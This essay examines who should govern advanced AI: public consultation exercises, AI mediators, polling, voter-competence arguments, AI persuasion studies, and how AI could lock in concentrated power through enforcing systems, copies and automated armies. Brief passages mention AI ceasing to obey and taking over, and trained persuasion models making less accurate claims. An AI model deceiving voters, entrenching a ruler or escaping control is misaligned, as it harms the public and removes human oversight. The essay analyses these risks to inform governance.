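OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten projects that each received $100,000 to test ways of consulting the public. One team's guidelines for AI assistants, including those on vaccine information, all won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But every session included a few people who strongly objected to stopping an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority votes overrode them. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so it is unclear how long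 a consultation's result remains valid.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This may overstate support for the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

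OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to adopt, and it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules that take priority over others, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI had some good reasons for caution, since a person judging one answer may not consider what would happen if millions of people used the same feature for political manipulation. But the company alone decided when those reasons justified overriding the participants' views.

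The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, argues that AI companies have shown they can consult the public but haven't let it decide much. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. But a small internal team, advised by Claude and some outside experts, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for the model in January 2026. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that under this constitution, Anthropic's instructions take precedence over those of the businesses and individuals who use Claude.

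### AI as a mediator

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to combine equality, wide participation and careful thought. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote, but most voters spend little time on the question. Very few people can sit in a citizens' assembly, though those who do have time to think. AI might ease this trade-off by mediating among far more people than a human could.

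Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" is the best-known attempt to use AI to help a group find common ground. People write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. People then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

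Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people and found that participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided after the discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that the AI's first drafts gave minority views weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised versions gave them somewhat more. The designers can adjust that balance by changing how the system counts the predicted votes, so whoever runs it has to decide how much weight a minority should get.

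These participants had to agree on a paragraph and had nothing to lose from the result. Agreement would be harder if the statement decided who got the income from AI. Agreement may also be the wrong goal, because a well-worded compromise can hide a dispute that people need to have. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the objection that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

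Even with a perfect mediator, deliberation takes time, because participants have to keep reading and writing as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could let millions of people take part in hundreds of decisions, but they would have to trust their representatives to argue for what they wanted. If one company built all the representatives, it could influence every vote.

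Landemore would start with a quick global consultation through AI chatbots, then hold online discussions among people, and finally convene citizens' assemblies whose conclusions could replace the earlier ones. She thinks only the AI companies can reach enough people quickly enough for the first stage. That would mean the companies help set the agenda for limiting their own power, so it would be very important to hold the later stages.

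### Whom people want in charge

Surveys suggest that most people want more public authority over AI, but they don't show much demand for deciding the details themselves. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between policy packages with different features. People generally preferred public regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of American voters by the AI Policy Institute, found that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 14% preferred no regulation. The institute campaigns for such standards, but wording alone probably doesn't explain so large a margin.

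People agree less about who should be in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted every option.

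The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked another 2,000 American adults who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. 65% thought that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions.

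Scientific organisations are small, unelected groups, so choosing them isn't directly a vote for collective control. People may want experts to run AI within limits that the public sets. Trust in government also varies by region. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia had the most confidence in their own governments to regulate AI, and that North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical.

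### Do many heads decide better?

The best-known mathematical argument for majority rule is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, votes honestly and decides independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If 10,001 people are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

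Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2012) relies more on diversity. People with different experiences notice different problems, so a group of ordinary citizens may find solutions that a group of similar experts would miss. She draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page's mathematical result that a diverse group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the result follows almost entirely from its assumptions. One is that some member can improve on any inferior solution the group gets stuck on. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, which rarely happens when people have different values.

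The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes don't cancel out, because many voters are wrong in the same direction, for example in underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. Voters also have little reason to learn more, since one vote almost never decides an election. In the Future of Life Institute survey, just under half of respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people. Those who knew least about what AI could do were the most likely to want technology companies to decide how to develop it.

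A citizens' assembly partly solves this problem. A member who has one vote in a hundred and is paid to study a question for several weekends has much more reason to learn about it than one voter among millions. But most people have no part in the decision, and whoever chooses the expert witnesses gains influence.

Advanced AI could give every voter a good adviser, but it could also destroy the independence that the jury theorem depends on. Suppose voters who think for themselves are each right 55% of the time, and the rest copy one AI adviser. If slightly more than 9% of voters copy the adviser, a large electorate gets the answer wrong whenever the adviser does, because 55% of the remaining voters is less than half of the electorate. The public is then only as reliable as the adviser.

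Several independent AI advisers would help voters. If five systems are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and each guides a fifth of the voters, the majority is right 94% of the time. A sole ruler could also consult five systems, but they would be more likely to share faults if the ruler controlled how all of them were built. Rival companies' systems may share faults too. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the comparison.

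### Blind spots and people without a vote

More information doesn't help much when most people share the same prejudice. In 1958, a Gallup poll found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. Most still disapproved in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans. The nine judges were less prejudiced than the public in that case, but in 1857 the same court had ruled that black Americans couldn't be citizens, so a small group can share the prejudices of its time too.

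Voters can also refuse to let other people vote. In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections. They approved it in 1971, but men in one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, refused women a vote in cantonal affairs until Switzerland's highest court overruled them in 1990. An independent court can therefore protect people the majority excludes, but only if the government obeys it.

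Foreigners are in a similar position when one country controls the most powerful AI. Its voters might keep the benefits for themselves and leave the rest of the world with the risks. Nobody would be a foreigner under either a single world ruler or a world electorate, but the electorate would also give everyone a vote.

Future people can't vote under any arrangement. An immortal ruler would have a personal interest in the distant future, but so would ordinary voters if medicine let everyone live for centuries. Some evidence suggests that people now alive can represent later generations if asked to. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo and colleagues had groups choose between a larger payment for themselves and a sustainable option that was better for later groups. When one member represented the later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% otherwise.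 The stakes were small, and a real electorate could ignore such a representative.

Animals also depend on how people vote. In 2018, 63% of California voters supported a ban on selling eggs and some meat from animals kept in very small spaces. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. A sole ruler could abolish factory farms at once or ignore every petition against them, depending on whether they cared about animals. Public control makes either extreme less likely and lets people who care keep trying to persuade the rest.

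If some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, a ruler whose power rested on their work would have a strong reason to deny it, and a public that lived on the income from that work would have a reason too. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar suggested that oligarchs could use biased AI systems to influence whether people think AI deserves rights. How AI systems with interests fared would therefore depend on how free people were to investigate whether such interests exist and to disagree with those who profited from denying them.

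None of these groups could rely on a sole ruler or a council to protect them. Either might care about them more than the public does, but if it didn't, the groups could do nothing about it. Under public control, they could at least seek allies among voters, though winning them over may take decades.

### Persuasion and the speed of change

People could keep the right to vote and still lose control if somebody else decided what they believed. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk to chatbots that supported a candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

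*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People in both studies had agreed to take part, and many voters might never start a political conversation with an AI. But these models are old, and a company or government with hundreds of millions of users wouldn't need to recruit volunteers.

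AI can also correct false beliefs. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024) found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Whether AI makes voters better or worse informed therefore depends a great deal on who controls it. Public control is least secure when a single company or the governing party supplies most people's information.

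People may not be able to avoid the problem by refusing to use AI. Hadshar told Qureshi that events and information could come so fast that nobody could keep up without AI to filter them. She thinks how journalists and judges get their information may matter even more, because they are better able than most voters to check the powerful. She also thinks AI tools might help ordinary people coordinate, which could make a majority quicker and more powerful than ever.

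80,000 Hours warns that if AI advances fast enough, voters may have little influence on what happens between elections. Careful consultation can take even longer than the gap between elections. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and officials worked out fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys. People on all sides praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

The public can't vote on every decision an AI workforce makes, but it can decide some things in advance. A legislature could set standing limits, such as a ban on using AI to monitor political opponents, and let regulators handle daily decisions within them. It could keep a citizens' assembly ready to meet within days when something new happens. It could also require the most consequential decisions to wait for a public vote, unless waiting would be too dangerous.

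A sole ruler could approve a decision faster than a parliament, but might not understand it. If AI systems make millions of important decisions a day, one person can follow even fewer of them than a parliament and its committees can. The ruler would have to rely on AI summaries, as voters do, with fewer independent people to notice mistakes in them.

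## Whether concentrated control could be undone

A cruel ruler who lasts twenty years does far less harm than an equally cruel one whose regime never ends. Suppose civilisation could last a million years and each year of bad rule does the same amount of harm. Twenty years of bad rule would take up 0.002% of that time, but even a 1% chance of the regime lasting the full million years would add 10,000 expected years of bad rule, 500 times as many. Someone who cares only about people now alive would see a smaller difference, since twenty years is a large part of anyone's life. For anyone who gives later generations much weight, how long a bad ruler's regime lasts could matter more than how bad each year of it is.

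In extracts from his book chapter on totalitarianism (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Nazi Germany lost a war after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes have a built-in weakness or the world was just lucky. If it was luck, a later regime could learn from its predecessors' mistakes. In another extract (Econlib, 2008), he guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

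### How a ruler's aims could outlast the ruler

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of aims and pursue them for millions, perhaps even trillions, of years. MacAskill explains how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AI system to enforce it. The power gives that system command of the police and army, and stores copies of the original system in many places. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

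Keeping several copies makes accidental change very unlikely. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three copies are corrupted is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, the chance that most are corrupted is less than one in a billion. But copying can't correct a mistake in the original, so if the developers gave the system a slightly wrong goal, every copy would have it.

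The argument therefore assumes that developers can give AI the goal they intend, that no outsider can destroy or overpower the system, and that somebody with enough power wants to build it. MacAskill doesn't think that person has to rule the world, since one country could lock in its own institutions if it kept its share of global power.

A regime could also become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who are secure for ten years, use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. They would then have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of lasting twenty periods, or about ten million years. If they could also halve the risk each time, they would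 have an 81% chance of never losing power.

### What has ended autocracies

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik looked at 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups. Uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise removed 30, assassins killed 20 and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures exclude natural deaths. They also cover rulers rather than regimes, and many of the coups only replaced one dictator with another.

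Caplan thinks succession after a ruler's death decides how long a totalitarian regime lasts. Such a regime has to let its future leaders learn from freer countries or it will fall behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Advanced AI could help the regime last by extending the ruler's life or imitating him. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That might be less stable than it sounds, because every copy would share Stalin's ambition and suspicion of rivals. An AI system that only enforced his written wishes would avoid this problem and wouldn't require him to live long. Even without AI, North Korea has passed power from father to son twice.

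Splits among insiders have been the greatest danger to dictators. A sole ruler could avoid them by replacing generals and ministers with obedient AI, but members of a small group could still turn on one another. The AI might also stop obeying, which would end the ruler's control but could lead to an AI takeover in which other people still had no say.

Revolt has been a weaker check on dictators than many people suppose. Only about a tenth of those in Svolik's count fell to uprisings. The economist Ludwig von Mises believed that dictators have to follow public opinion or face overthrow, but Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that Mises greatly overestimated the power of revolution. An automated army would make a revolt even less likely to succeed. A regime might also prevent discontent from arising. Caplan suggested on Econlib that it could use genetic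 tests to exclude likely dissenters, though genes predict political views too poorly for this to work well. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses. A dictator who chose those preferences could make the systems loyal and would not need to spy on them.

Foreign armies ended the regimes of Hitler, Pol Pot and Idi Amin. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and a ruler of one country might be safe from them if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence could eventually have this advantage in star systems too. The advantage would protect free societies as well as tyrannies, so whoever held territory at the start might keep it indefinitely.

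Economic failure usually ends a regime by turning people against it, such as unpaid soldiers, hungry crowds and officials who lose faith. A regime that didn't depend on those people could survive being poor. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Competition with other countries can also force a failing regime to reform, as the Soviet Union tried to do in the 1980s. A world regime would have no competitors, and if people had already invented nearly everything they ever would, no new technology would upset it.

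### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A leading country might make its rivals irrelevant without fighting them. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether economic growth alone could be enough.

Today, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. Advanced AI might change this by letting a country turn its output into more workers, as AI systems and robots. In Davidson's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. If one country starts with 60% of world output, then by the time its economy has grown tenfold, the rest of the world's has grown only two and a half times, and the leader's share is 86%. By the time the leader's economy has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

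The model leaves out trade. If the United States had 25% of world output and everyone else traded freely with one another, the others would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

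A leader that cut off trade would suffer too, because no country can make everything it needs. Computer chips, for example, depend on machines and skills from many countries. But if the leader's economy were doubling every year or faster, it might recover quickly. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually.

Davidson considers the spread of technology a much more serious obstacle. Rivals can copy inventions, steal designs and take apart any robot they buy. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If German manufacturers used American AI to learn how to build robots, those robots would be in Germany and could build more. To prevent this spread, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks that a small group that had seized power would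 be more willing to block these sales than a democracy, and that a bloc of democracies might do so to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would become rare once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a large condition, and Davidson deliberately excludes military intervention from his analysis.

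A temporary lead in technology could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than everyone else. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after its rivals had caught up in technology.

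Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but he finds it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The government would also have to allow this. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimates that soon after AI could do all human work, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would be far too slow. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first rapidly improves itself.

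### Why a ruler might still lose or give up control

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers lasting totalitarianism a somewhat lower priority than the greatest threats because it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. The later *AGI and Lock-in* answers much of the technical doubt by showing what a determined ruler could do with obedient AI, but it doesn't show that any ruler would do it.

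Herd doubts that a secure ruler would commit to fixed aims, because that would mean giving up the freedom to change course. If a ruler had a 2% chance each century of permanently handing back power, there would be an 87% chance of it happening within 10,000 years. But a ruler who keeps that freedom can still deny it to everyone else, and the 2% chance might not stay constant. MacAskill worries that people will eventually be able to edit their own minds. A religious zealot might then choose to become incapable of doubt.

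MacAskill accepts that a dictator might think carefully and give up power, but considers it unlikely. Dictators don't have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them, and power helps people protect whatever they value. Even a well-meaning ruler might think it reckless to hold an election that a fascist could win.

### How each arrangement could turn into another

| Change | What could cause it | How AI might affect it |
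|---|---|---|
| One ruler to a small group | The ruler shares power, or dies without a clear heir | Less likely, because the ruler needs no partners and may not die |
| One ruler to the public | The ruler gives up power, or loses a war or revolution | Depends much more on the ruler's own choice |
| Small group to one ruler | One member gets rid of the others | Easier if one member can command the AI alone, harder if it obeys only joint orders |
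| Small group to the public | Members agree to elections, or a faction seeks public support | Less likely, because public support is worth less to a faction |
| The public to a small group or one ruler | A coup, an emergency or gradual loss of control | Easier, because it takes fewer people |

Econlib's *The Elusive Goal of Political Stability* argues that rule by a narrow elite, open democracy, tyranny and civil war are all unstable, and that each can turn into another. For example, a narrow elite faces constant pressure to admit more people. AI could reduce that pressure on a small group without reducing the rivalry among its members.

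Davidson describes how economic growth could make a group shrink. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to begin, since almost anyone could be in the next group to lose. A shared ideology or a binding agreement might also keep the group from splitting.

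Broad control has been fairly durable in some countries. 80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But those democracies had soldiers and officials who could refuse illegal orders. Dispersed access to advanced AI could be less stable if one owner could overpower the others.

Broad control could also be lost, which matters just as much. Suppose it has a 1% chance each century of giving way to concentrated control. If that change is permanent, broad control has only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If there is instead a 2% chance each century of restoring it, the public will be in charge about two-thirds of the time in the long run. So defenders of broad control need either a way to restore it or safeguards that make its loss extremely unlikely.

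AI could provide such safeguards. MacAskill suggests it could enforce a constitution based on liberal ideas, and some of the American founders' values might then last for an extremely long time. That would also be a form of lock-in, and could preserve the founding generation's mistakes. It would be safer to lock in only a few rules, such as a ban on anyone taking sole control of the most powerful systems, and leave the public free to change everything else.

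Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* warns that a single democratic world government could become totalitarian and that, as Bostrom also noted, people would have no other country to move to. Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about global catastrophe could lead countries to unite and so create the danger of totalitarianism. In the discussion of his 2005 extracts, one reader replied that a planned world federation would be safer than an empire that arose by chance, since a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse to take extra powers. Another answered that governments already ignore written limits and would do so more readily if nobody could leave.

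### Who is likelier to give power back?

A sole ruler can restore shared power without anyone's agreement. King Juan Carlos of Spain inherited most of Francisco Franco's powers in 1975 and helped replace the dictatorship with a democracy. But he needed the support of politicians, officers and the public to keep his throne. A ruler with an automated army wouldn't need that support.

In a small group, members can stop one another from clinging to power. When Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule of Chile in 1988, the head of the air force publicly admitted the defeat before the government did. The other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers, and he left the presidency in 1990. They could refuse because each commanded his own forces.

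A group's rules can matter more than its size. Suppose each possible ruler has a 30% chance of wanting to return power to the public. A sole ruler then does so 30% of the time, and a majority of a nine-member council about 10% of the time. If the council keeps control until all nine agree to give it up, the chance is only about two in 100,000. But if its control ends on a set date unless all nine agree to continue, the chance is 96%. (These figures assume that the members make up their minds independently and that they obey the rule.)

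### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had an emergency office with a time limit, and for about 300 years it worked well. In a crisis, the Senate could ask one of the two consuls, the elected heads of government, to name a dictator. The dictator could give orders to everyone, including the consuls, but for no more than six months and usually for a single task. Rome had more than 80 dictatorships before 201 BC, some just to hold an election, and dictators normally stepped down on time. In the most famous story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. Roman historians wrote that story down centuries later, so much of it may be legend.

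Machiavelli explained in his *Discourses on Livy* why the Roman dictatorship was safe. Dictators held power for a limited time and a limited task, and the consuls, the Senate and the tribunes, who defended the common people, all stayed in place. He contrasted this with a council of ten men whom the Romans appointed in 451 BC to write down the laws. The council ruled without consuls or tribunes to restrain it, and according to tradition, the second such council refused to leave office. The army also made the dictatorship safer, because early dictators commanded citizens who went home after a campaign and had little to gain from keeping their commander in power.

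By the first century BC, Roman soldiers relied on their generals for land and money. Sulla captured Rome with his own army in 82 BC, became dictator without a time limit and had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of his opponents killed. He resigned after rewriting the constitution, but nobody could have made him. Julius Caesar became dictator for eleven days, later for a year, then for ten years, and finally for life in 44 BC. Assassins killed him soon afterwards, and Rome abolished the office. In 43 BC, a law gave Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus emergency powers for five years. They renewed those powers, but within about twelve years Octavian had pushed Lepidus aside, defeated Antony and become sole ruler. He ruled as the emperor Augustus, without the title of dictator.

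Rome's time limit on dictators held when the people who would have to enforce it didn't depend on the dictator. AI could make such a limit much more reliable. Military and police systems could be built to accept emergency orders only until a set date, unless several bodies that the ruler didn't appoint approved an extension. Unlike Roman soldiers, these systems wouldn't keep following a general in return for land.

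A time limit on a ruler's control of AI would work only if the ruler couldn't retrain the systems, build new ones or take over the bodies that approve an extension. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis held every seat in parliament, which renewed it twice. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the National Assembly.

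A Roman dictator's six-month term was too short for him to create a new army or transform the economy. If AI were advancing quickly, an emergency ruler might gain enough power in six months to ignore the expiry date. The term would need to be much shorter, perhaps a few weeks, and the powers much narrower, such as halting dangerous AI projects but not directing them.
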